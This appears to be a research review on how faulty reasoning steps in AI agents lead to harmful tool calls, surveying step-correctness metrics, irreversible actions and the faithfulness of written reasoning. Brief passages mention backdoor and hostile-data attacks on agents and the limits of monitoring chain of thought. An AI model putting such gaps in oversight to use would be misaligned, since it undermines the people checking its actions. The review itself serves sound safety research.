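# Errors inside chain-of-thought steps and unsafe tool use by AI agents

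## How an agent turns reasoning into tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It picks an action, gets the result back, and picks another until the task ends. The actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function or command, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Before many of these calls, the model writes out some reasoning about what to do (its chain of thought). A mistake in that reasoning can carry over into a tool call, which can then affect a real file, account or machine.

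The model only produces text. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a tool's name and a set of arguments, other software runs the operation, and the output goes back into the conversation. That software usually belongs to the application's developer, but Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search. A developer can add a guard between the request and its execution, meaning a separate check that can block the call.

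### Once round the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools, information about the working directory and the user's message. The model returns some reasoning about adding the diagram and a call to a tool named "shell". The call's arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the directory to run it in. Codex runs the command and adds the reasoning, the call and the printed text to the prompt. The printed text is the observation, the term for whatever the environment returns after a tool call. Codex then queries the model again, and the next piece of reasoning starts from this longer prompt. The loop stops when the model produces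 a message for the user instead of another call, which may be after hundreds of calls.

Because the prompt accumulates, a false statement from an early pass is still there on later passes, alongside genuine observations. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a compressed version, which may or may not retain the false statement. OpenAI's interface returns the reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, so a developer searching a Codex log for the faulty inference is reading the summary rather than the full reasoning.

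The ordered record of reasoning, calls and observations is the trace. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write it as

τ = (o₀, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (r_T, a_T, o_T)),

where o₀ is what the agent sees at the start, and r, a and o are the recorded reasoning (if there is any), the action and the observation at each pass. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and on the whole trace so far. One of their traces shows how small a wrong turn can be. An agent using Delta's website clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" into it. Its output at the following step shows that it has registered the problem, and three steps later it reopens the Delta page and carries on. The mistake cost a few steps and nothing else.

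Errors can enter at more than one point in an agent's loop of thought, action and result. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined the logs of three program-repair agents and labelled how neighbouring parts relate. Thought and action are aligned if, for example, the agent plans to inspect the uses of a function and then searches for calls to it. If a test fails and the agent's next thought is that the bug is fixed, it has misread the result, which can lead to a tool call that follows logically from a false belief.

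### Where the pattern comes from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the interleaving of written reasoning with actions. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. The paper enlarges the set A of actions available in an environment to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L is called a thought. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it adds to the context from which the model chooses its next step. Under this definition, a thought can have external effects, including harmful ones, only by influencing a later action in A.

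The ReAct experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model far weaker than the agents of late 2026, with a handful of human-written traces in the prompt. The results were more mixed than ReAct's later popularity suggests. It scored higher than chain of thought alone on Fever, a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%), but lower on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages (27.4% against 29.4%).

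In a hand-labelled sample of the HotpotQA runs, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought alone and none of the failures with ReAct, where the model could look things up. The share caused by reasoning errors, which included loops of repeated thoughts and actions, rose from 16% to 47%. These are shares of failures in a small sample, so they do not give the overall rate of either error. Still, looking things up seems to have removed invention as a source of failure and left faulty reasoning as the largest that remained.

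Researchers disagree about why ReAct helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its gains on tasks such as the household text game AlfWorld to close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the problem, rather than to the content of the reasoning or its interleaving with actions. If that is right, the presence of a thought just before an action is weak evidence that the thought produced the action.

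### Two meanings of "step"

Anyone who reads about errors in reasoning steps will meet two literatures that use the word "step" for different things.

In research on mathematical reasoning, a step is one line of a solution, an inference that may or may not follow from the lines before it. Much of the work on process reward models, which score each step instead of only the final result, concerns these steps. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) gives the example of Math-Shepherd, a method that assigns a correctness score to each mathematical inference.

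In research on agents, a step is usually a whole turn of the loop. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, treat the thought, the action and the observation as a single unit. For Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, the unit is one message from the agent, including any call it makes. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) uses one decision, with a correct and an incorrect action to choose between given the history so far. (Product documentation adds a further wrinkle: at OpenAI a "turn" runs from the user's message to the final reply and can contain many passes through the loop.)

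A turn can contain thirty inferences or no visible ones. For example, an agent that has to free disk space might reason that backups older than 90 days are expendable, that a certain folder dates from January, that it is now June, and that it can therefore delete the folder. Every inference is valid, but if somebody has copied this week's backups into that folder, the agent will delete them too. A check of intra-step correctness, which tests only whether a step's conclusion follows from the premises stated in it, will not catch this. A turn can also be harmless despite a bad inference, as when an agent gets the folder's age wrong but only lists its contents.

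Fan and colleagues say their scoring also uses a different notion of error from the one in mathematics, because failures in tool use mostly arise from interactions with an environment. They give each turn +1 if it advances the task and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A 0, which has no obvious counterpart in a proof, goes to a turn that is reasonable but gains nothing, as when a valid web address returns a "not found" page.

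There is some direct evidence that checkers made for one kind of step do not work well on the other. Qiu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct attempt data-analysis questions from the DABStep benchmark several times each, then used various checkers to pick the best attempt. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics, accuracy fell from 29.6% when it chose among four attempts to 24.0% when it chose among sixteen. Taking the most common answer instead gave 34.7% with four attempts and 38.0% with sixteen.

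Qiu and colleagues trace such failures to two tendencies of general-purpose checkers. The checkers miss silent errors, where code runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km buffer zone on a map, and the checker marked the step correct even though the zone was missing. The checkers also penalize useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning the data's real layout from the resulting error message.

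The comparison changes both the unit and the subject matter, from mathematics to data analysis, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from the meaning of "step" alone. The problem is still hard with the right unit. Qiu and colleagues trained a checker, DataPRM, on whole agent turns and let it run its own code. With sixteen attempts, it reached 40.9%, about three points better than majority vote. Either way, the rate at which a model's inferences are correct should not be used as the rate at which its turns are correct.

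### Why a series of calls is unlike a written answer

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which one can always roll back by cutting off the end, from the state of the outside world, which one can roll back only in part. For example, if an agent has already sent an email, deleting the reasoning step where it decided to do so does not recall the email.

The order of tool calls matters because each call has preconditions, which are facts about the current state that must hold for it to run. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit the tool's required format, the explicit preconditions hold at that moment, and any value the call refers to already exists and has the right type. A series of calls is executable up to a given point if each call up to that point can run in the state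 left by the earlier ones. In a customer-service workflow, for instance, an agent fetches a record and passes its identifier to tools for updating, paying and notifying. A later call can be well formed and still fail because the identifier is stale or the agent skipped a required earlier step.

Such failures are common even in runs that complete the task. When Rezaeian and colleagues had GPT-5.4 work from an unchecked plan, it completed 94% of 200 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL v3, but every call executed in only 47% of the runs.

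A mistaken call is often less harmful when it fails its preconditions, because the environment rejects it and the agent gets an error message it can use. If the agent gives the wrong file name and a file with that name exists, the call meets every precondition and runs.

What happens after a tool call depends on whether anyone can undo its effect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever makes the repair must already have the power to write that state back without help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last requirement rules out exact restoration for most communication, because people who read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted.

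Restoring an earlier state can also destroy data. In their tests, restoring a file to its saved version erased edits that someone else had made since. Dropping a table that an agent had created could delete a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent changed it.

A tool call is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with the means at hand, so whether a deletion is irreversible can depend on whether someone took a backup first. It also depends on the call's arguments as well as the tool, so Waghmare and Sufi let their ratings depend on both. Their draft registry sorts 536 real tools into five classes. It puts 333 of them in the lowest class, which covers calls that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. Those counts are rough. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings with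 AI assistance, only 75 matched the registry, and most of the rest came out more severe.

### What counts as a loss of security

The usual definition of security has three parts. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a loss of each:

- A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorized disclosure of information. An agent has to send salary data to a colleague, picks the wrong one of two contacts with the same surname, and emails the file outside the company.
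- A loss of integrity is the unauthorized modification or destruction of information. An agent means to correct one customer's address, leaves out the condition that limits the update to that customer, and overwrites the address of every customer in the table.
- A loss of availability is the disruption of access to information or to a system. An agent takes a busy server for an idle one and shuts it down, and nobody can log in.

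None of these definitions mentions an attacker. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists attacks on agents through hostile data and planted backdoors separately from the risk that a model nobody has tampered with behaves in a way that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The file leaves the company whether an attacker plants the false belief that the second contact is the right one or the agent arrives at it unaided.

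The three parts may not cover every harm an agent can do. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to that request, describes an agent whose user tells it to delete the past month's emails and every email from one particular sender. The user wants to delete only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes all those that meet either. The wording arguably supports the agent's reading, so calling this an error requires some knowledge of what the user meant. Anthropic also imagines an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it has permission to read. This does not technically breach confidentiality, but the company would be unhappy about it.

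The disagreement is about what "unauthorized" means. Neither case is a security failure if it means "beyond the permissions granted", but both are if it means "beyond what the user or operator intended". The second definition requires someone to establish what was intended, which the trace may not show. It is still more useful for studying errors in reasoning, because an agent that acts on a false belief typically has valid credentials.

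In the email case, one inference about the meaning of the word "and" determined which messages the agent deleted. Many other bad inferences cause no harm because the agent corrects them a line later, the environment rejects the call, or the call only reads a file. When does a faulty reasoning step lead to a harmful call, and how could one tell?

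## What makes a single reasoning step correct

Determining whether a faulty step led to a harmful tool call requires a way to identify faulty steps. Most research on this concerns written solutions to problems, where a step is one inference rather than a whole turn of an agent's loop.

*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) proposed a definition that carries over fairly well to agents. It treats a chain of thought as an informal proof and each sentence in it as a step. A step contains one or more claims. One claim is the conclusion, and any others are premises. In one of the paper's examples, the premises are that moons orbit planets and that Earth is a planet, and the conclusion is that the Moon orbits Earth.

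They judge a step on three properties:

- A step has intra-step correctness if its conclusion follows from the premises stated in that step.
- It has inter-step correctness if its conclusion is consistent with the task input and with earlier conclusions.
- It is informative if it adds something new that helps in reaching the answer.

In one step of its attempt at the same question, a model took as premises that Earth is a planet and the Moon is a moon, and concluded that both are planets. The conclusion does not follow, and even if it did, it would not help explain the orbit. A step that repeats an earlier one word for word is correct but adds no information.

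The distinction between the two kinds of correctness is still in use. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid if its steps are locally correct under the domain's rules and consistent with one another and with the final conclusion.

### From definition to scores

ReCEval splits each sentence into claims before it scores anything. To do this, it uses an off-the-shelf model that finds who does what to whom, and it normally takes the last claim as the conclusion. A word such as "because" or "since" marks the claim after it as a premise instead.

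The strict score for intra-step correctness is the probability that the premises entail the conclusion:

intra-correct = P_entail(premises; conclusion)

The probability comes from a natural language inference model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. A conclusion that is compatible with the premises but not entailed by them scores low. Prasad and colleagues chose this scoring so that steps with unsupported claims would fail.

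But people often leave premises out and still reason well. For such steps there is a relaxed score based on pointwise V-information (PVI), which measures how much easier a text y becomes for a language model to predict once the model has read another text x:

PVI(x → y) = log g[x](y) − log g′[∅](y)

Here x is the premises and y is the conclusion. The term g[x](y) is the probability that a model assigns to y when given x, and g′[∅](y) is the probability from a model given no input. If the conclusion has a probability of 0.2 with the premises and 0.05 without them, the PVI is log(0.2/0.05), or about 1.4. In practice, Prasad and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the length of the text. A positive PVI counts in the step's favour, but a conclusion can be easy to predict without following logically.

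For inter-step correctness, ReCEval compares the conclusion with each statement r in the task input and with each earlier conclusion, and keeps the worst result:

inter-correct = 1 − max_r P_contradict(r; conclusion)

If the classifier gives a 90% probability that the conclusion contradicts some earlier statement, the step scores at most 0.1, even if the conclusion is consistent with every other statement.

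Informativeness is again a PVI, this time of the step with respect to the answer, given the steps before it:

info-gain = PVI(step i → answer | steps before i)

This formula uses the answer the model gave, whether or not it is correct, so a step that leads quickly to a wrong answer counts as informative.

ReCEval scores a whole chain by taking the lowest step score on each measure. The idea that a chain is only as good as its worst step comes from *ROSCOE*, an earlier set of metrics by Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022). They reasoned that a contradiction anywhere in a chain means the overall argument has failed. ROSCOE has 18 metrics in four groups, which target nine types of error, from grammar and arithmetic to missing steps. Many of the metrics measure resemblance. For example, a step scores well on the alignment metrics if it is close in meaning to some sentence of the problem.

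### How well the scores found errors

Prasad and colleagues tested ReCEval by inserting errors into correct chains from Entailment Bank, a set of elementary science questions with human-written reasoning. They also used human ratings of model-written solutions to GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

They evaluated each metric with Somers' D, which is the probability that the metric ranks a randomly chosen sound chain above a randomly chosen flawed one, minus the probability that it ranks the sound one below. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, a metric scoring 0.89 ranks about 94 or 95 pairs in 100 correctly, and one scoring 0.39 ranks about 70 correctly.

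| What the metric had to detect | ReCEval | Best earlier metric | ReCEval score behind the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted hallucination | 0.89 | 0.62 | Relaxed (PVI) |
| Inserted negation | 0.88 | 0.82 | Contradiction |
| Premise and conclusion swapped | 0.39 | 0.22 | Relaxed (PVI) |
| Overall quality on GSM-8K | 0.36 | 0.28 | Strict entailment |

The ReCEval column gives the best of its correctness scores for each row, and no single score did well on every row. The PVI score got only 0.14 on negations, presumably because adding "not" barely changes how predictable a sentence is. The contradiction score got 0.45 on hallucinations. Swaps were hard for all of the scores. A swapped step contains the same claims as the original, and only the direction of the inference is wrong. Errors in splitting sentences into claims caused part of the difficulty. When the correct claims were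 supplied, the strict score on swaps in the development data rose from 0.37 to 0.54.

ReCEval's lead over ROSCOE on inserted errors also depends on the version of the test. Golovneva and colleagues inserted errors into facts copied from the problem statement, so a simple comparison with the problem could expose them. Prasad and colleagues moved the errors to intermediate conclusions, which is more realistic. On the original version, ROSCOE scored 0.85 for hallucinations and ReCEval scored 0.89.

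The bigger concern is that scores drop when errors are real rather than inserted. ReCEval's correctness scores reached at most 0.28 on hallucinations that models had actually produced in GSM-8K solutions. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, saw the same pattern with language models as judges. GPT-4o correctly classified 75% of steps in GSM-8K solutions with artificial errors and 54% in those with naturally occurring errors. They conclude that inserted errors are a poor proxy for genuine ones, and the 0.89 should probably be read with that in mind.

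These 2023 results come from a small classifier and T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, so the scores are more dated than the definition.

### Reasoning about code

Much of the work agents do is coding, and in *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ReCEval on reasoning about code. Their benchmark, CodeRQ-Bench, contains 732 pieces of reasoning about coding tasks, generated by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which experts labelled as correct or incorrect. They also built VERA, an evaluator in which GPT-4o-mini judges the reasoning as a whole and can search the web to check technical claims. The table gives Somers' D for ReCEval and VERA.

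| Task | Pieces of reasoning | ReCEval | VERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing functions (CoderEval-RE) | 230 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Fixing GitHub issues (SWEbench-RE) | 111 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Summarizing code (ClassEval-RE) | 139 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Detecting bugs (DebugBench-RE) | 252 | −0.09 | 0.44 |

None of ReCEval's results differs reliably from chance in the accompanying significance tests. These results are not fully comparable with those from 2023, because Li and colleagues averaged ReCEval's three measures into one score, whereas Prasad and colleagues reported the best score for each error type. Averaging may have weakened ReCEval's results, but the worked cases suggest a more basic problem.

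ReCEval gave a score of 0.21 to a correct chain that plans a function for parsing a version number: split the string at the dots, convert each part to an integer, and return the integers as a tuple. These steps are instructions, with no premises or conclusions in the ordinary sense, and a classifier trained on everyday prose may treat "split" and "convert" as contradictory statements. Scoring a chain by its worst step amplifies such errors. A long, correct analysis of a bug-free program scored about 0.09 because the classifier misclassified a few of its steps. Averaging over steps has the opposite fault, because a fatal error barely lowers the score when there are many good steps.

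Reasoning that is coherent but false is the more serious problem for preventing harm. In another case, a plan to reset Python's logging system while a program is running included a call to `logging.shutdown()`, which Python's documentation reserves for program exit. CaSE, an evaluator that scores each step for relevance and coherence, gave all ten steps full marks. The steps fit together, but the plan relies on a false belief about what the function is for.

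Li and colleagues examined 1,069 misjudgements by ReCEval and two other evaluators. In 709 of them, the evaluator gave bad reasoning a high score. A common cause was that the evaluator had not checked a claim against anything outside the text. VERA's results also suggest that outside checks help, since its score on GitHub issues fell from 0.28 to −0.04 without web search. Even with web search, VERA orders only about 64% to 72% of pairs correctly. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might well do better.

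### Four versions of one deletion

In this invented example, a user asks an agent on 30 June to delete every snapshot (a saved copy of a disk) that is more than 30 days old from the company's test account. The agent should therefore delete any snapshot in that account created before the cut-off of 31 May. One step of its reasoning might go in any of the following four ways.

| Step | Reasoning | Calls that follow | Effect |
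| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Snapshot A dates from 14 May. That is before the cut-off of 31 May, so A is due for deletion. | `list_snapshots()`, `delete_snapshot("A")` | The agent deletes what the user wanted gone. |
| Invalid inference | Snapshot B dates from 12 June. The cut-off is 31 May, so B is earlier than the cut-off and due for deletion. | `list_snapshots()`, `delete_snapshot("B")` | The test account loses an 18-day-old backup. |
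| False premise | These credentials belong to the test account. They list snapshot P, from 3 May, which is before the cut-off, so P is due for deletion. | `list_snapshots()`, `delete_snapshot("P")` | The credentials belong to production, which loses a backup. |
| Conflict with an earlier note | Snapshot C dates from 20 May. That is before the cut-off, so C is due for deletion. | `read_ticket()`, `list_snapshots()`, `delete_snapshot("C")` | After reading the ticket, the agent had noted that C must be kept for an audit. That copy is gone. |

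All four runs end in a well-formed call to the same tool, and in each case the environment accepts it.

The step about snapshot B fails the intra-step test because 12 June is not earlier than 31 May. A good checker can detect this from the step alone. ReCEval's contradiction score might still miss the error, because it compares the conclusion with one statement at a time. No single statement in the trace forbids deleting B, but B's date and the user's instruction together do.

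With snapshot C, the inference is valid, but the conclusion conflicts with something the agent had already established. A checker that examines each step in isolation will pass it. The checker also needs to look far enough back, because an agent's note may be dozens of calls old. When Prasad and colleagues limited the contradiction score to the immediately preceding step, its Somers' D on negations fell from 0.90 to 0.79.

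The production case is the most worrying of the four. The step passes the strict intra-step test because P would have been due for deletion if the credentials had belonged to the test account. It also passes the inter-step test if nothing in the trace reveals whose credentials they are, because no statement then contradicts the conclusion. Validity guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true.

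ReCEval does not directly check a step's premises. Both of its correctness scores evaluate the conclusion. This does little harm on Entailment Bank, which supplies facts that everyone accepts. But an agent has to find its own facts, and some of its assumptions will be wrong.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a benchmark for reasoning checkers, grades a step's factual claims separately from its logic. It compares the claims with sources and the logic with earlier steps. If a step contains both, it grades each as if the other were correct.

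The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls the factual side of correctness groundedness and the logical side validity. In their example, the false claim that Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps said that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. On the benchmark just mentioned, they found that how well evaluators judged groundedness correlated only weakly with how well they judged validity, so a checker that is good at logic may be poor at facts.

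For an agent, even groundedness is too narrow, because it means being true to the input. In the snapshot example, the user's request contains nothing about who owns the credentials, and the agent can only learn this from the environment by making another call. If the agent first runs the read-only call `get_account_name()` and gets back "production", the same reasoning about P conflicts with an observation in the trace. An inter-step check can detect that conflict, whereas it could not detect the false premise without the call.

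### Why "step error" has to be a broad term

"Step error" is best used for any fault inside a step, whether an invalid inference, a false premise or a conflict with what is already known. A definition limited to invalid inferences would exclude both snapshot C and the loss of the production backup. An invalid inference calls for redoing the inference, a false premise for checking the environment, and a conflict with what is already known for rereading the trace. A false premise is a step error whether the agent made it up, got it by misreading an observation or received it from an attacker.

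Another reason to keep the kinds of error under one heading is a logical one, that the line between them can move. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, sorted the errors that GPT-4o and four older or smaller models made on law-school questions about US civil procedure. They argue that a wrong conclusion from correct premises is really a wrong conclusion from incomplete ones. The step in snapshot B, for example, becomes valid if one adds the unstated premise that 12 June comes before 31 May. That premise is false, so the step still contains an error, but the error is now factual instead of logical. Any invalid inference can be made valid this way. Counts of "logic errors" and "factual errors" therefore depend partly on how readily the labeller supplies unstated premises, while the total number of step errors should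 be steadier.

False premises can also come from the agent's own earlier work. Suppose it miscalculates the cut-off as 5 June, then validly concludes that a snapshot from 1 June must be removed, although it is only 29 days old. Mukherjee and colleagues call the miscalculation a native error and the later step an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in isolation but relies on an earlier incorrect step. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* leaves the correctness of a logical step undefined once an earlier logical step has failed. Under the broad definition, the step about the 1 June snapshot is a step error because its premise is false, but the arithmetic is the first error and the one to fix.

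Accumulation errors are hard to spot. In wrong solutions to GSM-8K problems, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 13% of them when it had the whole solution so far in view, and Llama 3.1 70B only 12%. Mukherjee and colleagues then had the models pick out the earlier steps on which each step relied and check it against those alone. A simple rule flagged any valid step with a faulty premise. The rates rose to 45% and 58%. (The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with the error labels in five.)

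### Cases that strain the definition

All reasoning leaves things out. The sound step about snapshot A omits that 14 May and 31 May are in the same year, which nobody would want an agent to write down. How much a step may omit is a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier note that the annotators of one dataset counted the statement that a part of something is present in that thing as a necessary step, while the annotators of another did not.

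Two examples in the ReCEval paper show that a reasoning step can't always be judged without the steps before it. In one chain, the step "gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit Earth" counts as an error because nothing has established that the Moon orbits Earth. In another chain, nearly the same sentence is part of the reference solution because the previous step established that fact.

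The relaxed PVI score is designed to allow such gaps, which is reasonable for a school science question. It is riskier with agents, because the unstated premise is often the one that matters. A real trace would rarely include "these credentials belong to the test account" and would go straight from P's date to the deletion. A checker that fills in whatever seems obvious will assume that premise when it should have checked it. A workable compromise might be to allow unstated premises that are true whatever the state of the environment, such as the order of the months, but require evidence for any that depend on which account, file or machine the agent is using.

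An exploratory guess can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is good. For example, an agent might write that the credentials are probably for the test account and that it will check, then find that they belong to production. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics work poorly on reasoning that includes hesitation and backtracking. A wrong step still scores low even if the model later retracts it, and under the worst-step rule it lowers the score of the whole chain.

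It seems better to judge a guess by how certain the agent treats it as being. "Probably the test account" is a fair statement of uncertainty if the agent has some grounds for it. It becomes a step error once the agent treats it as settled and deletes something. VERA has a similar mechanism, which deducts points if a task is ambiguous and the reasoning ignores the ambiguity. In one CodeRQ-Bench case, the task was to write a function that sets certain options in the programming language R, but it did not specify which options. The model picked some and wrote them into the code as if the task had specified them. CaSE gave the chain full marks, although the experts had labelled it incorrect. Removing the ambiguity check changed VERA's overall results only slightly, so the evidence that it helps is modest.

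The last hard case is a right conclusion with a bad derivation. The agent reaches the correct verdict on snapshot A despite its mistaken cut-off of 5 June, and it makes the same call as in the sound version, so the result doesn't reveal the mistake. The step is still an error, because the same cut-off will lead the agent to wrongly condemn the snapshot from 1 June. Mishra and colleagues likewise count a right conclusion from false premises as an error in its own right. This is common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding that up to 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems, rested on invalid reasoning.

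Some of those correct answers may not depend on the written reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut cases in which the model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid derivation alongside it. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity, whether the written reasoning is sound, from faithfulness, whether the model relied on it. The snapshot example assumed that the reasoning was faithful and that each deletion resulted from the sentence before it. If the agent would have deleted snapshot B regardless of what it wrote about 12 June, correcting that sentence would not have saved the backup.

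## Whether the written reasoning decides the tool call

Before deleting snapshot B, the agent in the example wrote that 12 June comes before 31 May. Anyone who blames the lost backup on that inference is accepting four separate claims:

- Reasoning to conclusion: the verdict that B was due for deletion followed from what the agent had written about the dates.
- Conclusion to chosen call: the agent then requested the call that its verdict recommended.
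- Chosen call to executed call: the machine ran the command that the agent had written.
- Text to computation: the written words helped to produce the call, and did not just accompany a choice that the model had made in some other way.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. An agent can get the dates wrong and still keep the snapshot, or reason correctly and then delete the wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar chain, from a model's internal computation to its written trace, its actions and the monitoring of those actions, and identifies separate limits at each link. Much of the apparent disagreement in this research arises because studies measured different links.

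### Poker, where every decision has a reference answer

Few agent tasks come with a correct action for every decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, got round this with a simulator for Texas Hold'em poker in which a language model plays every seat. The reference action depends on two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand, which the simulator estimates from 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

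pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

For example, a player who must put in 10 chips to contest a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and call in between. This rule falls well short of optimal poker, but it gives a fixed standard.

Wang first tested whether models do what they say they will do. The models reasoned in prose, wrote a line stating their decision, and then gave the action in a format the simulator could execute. The table shows how often the decision and the action disagreed for each method Wang used to extract the decision.

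| Model | Decision inferred from the prose | Decision read from its own line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not measurable | 1.4% |

The high figures come from a naive parser that searches the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and takes the last one it finds. Models often mention several options before settling on one, so the parser frequently picks an option that the model had rejected. Anyone who measures unfaithfulness this way is mostly measuring the parser. (The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of responses that contained a decision line.)

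A mismatch below 2% is less impressive than it sounds, because the decision line comes just before the action and the model has to do little more than copy a word. In a real agent, several paragraphs or calls may separate a conclusion from the call that acts on it.

The rate is also low outside poker. When Bouzenia and Pradel labelled the logs of three program-repair agents by hand, the action did not match the preceding thought in 1.4% of cases for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover. These are old systems, and RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5. Of RepairAgent's 30 failing runs, 12 contained at least one mismatch, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. Part of that difference comes from length, since failing runs averaged 40 passes through the loop and successful ones 22. The mismatch rate per pass was 1.4% in failing runs and 0.8% in successful ones.

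A single mismatch between the written reasoning and the tool call can add many passes to a run, though. While repairing a bug called Compress_13, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available at pass 6, but the run continued to pass 38.

### Conclusions that do not follow

The weaker link in the poker study is the one before the decision. To examine it, Wang had the models write four labelled lines before each action, giving their equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands this way and matched the reference in 62.1% of its decisions. In 653 of its errors all four lines were readable, so Wang could sort them by cause:

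- In 37.8%, the equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- Another 28.8% were borderline cases near a threshold.
- In the remaining 33.4%, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them.

In one of the misapplications, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule to raise with any equity above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. It then called, and wrote that "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." This step lacks intra-step correctness because the conclusion contradicts premises stated a line or two earlier.

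In 99.5% of the 218 misapplications, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding where the rule implied a raise. Its equity exceeded the threshold for raising by a wide margin, 0.19 on average. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err about equally in both directions, so the likelier cause is hedging, where a remark about a "weak hand" overrides the arithmetic.

That argument is weaker if the rule implied a raise in most hands. A raise is the boldest action available, so any other action counts as cautious, and the errors would look one-sided whatever their cause.

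An experiment gives better support for the hedging account. Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplication fell from 13.9% of Haiku's decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The instruction gave Haiku no new information about the hand, so the errors that disappeared, about half of the total, cannot have come from an inability to do the comparison.

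Two things limit how far this result applies to other agents. The prompt dictated the rule that Haiku restated, so some of the overrides may have been sensible poker. For example, calling with 42% equity against several opponents is not reckless. The mix of errors also varies by model. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which its developers trained to reason before answering, misapplied the rule in only 8.4% of its 466 interpretable errors, while 51.5% came from bad equity estimates. A checker that tests only whether decisions follow from stated premises could therefore catch about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors but only about a twelfth of DeepSeek's.

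It is also unclear what the bias towards caution would mean for tool calls. Leaving an old backup alone looks cautious, but so does shutting down a server that might be compromised.

### Knowing that a tool is needed, and calling it

Other researchers put the main gap later, between what a model knows and what it does. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the decision whether to call a tool. They had four small models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary for a model on that question only if it was right all ten times. Then they offered the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions and recorded whether it called the tool.

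On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B either made a tool call it didn't need or skipped one it needed in 26.5% of cases. The rate was 38.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 41.7% for Qwen3-8B and 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. On factual questions, the rates ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. Most of Qwen3-8B's tool-use errors on arithmetic were unneeded calls, while Llama-3.2-3B more often skipped calls it needed.

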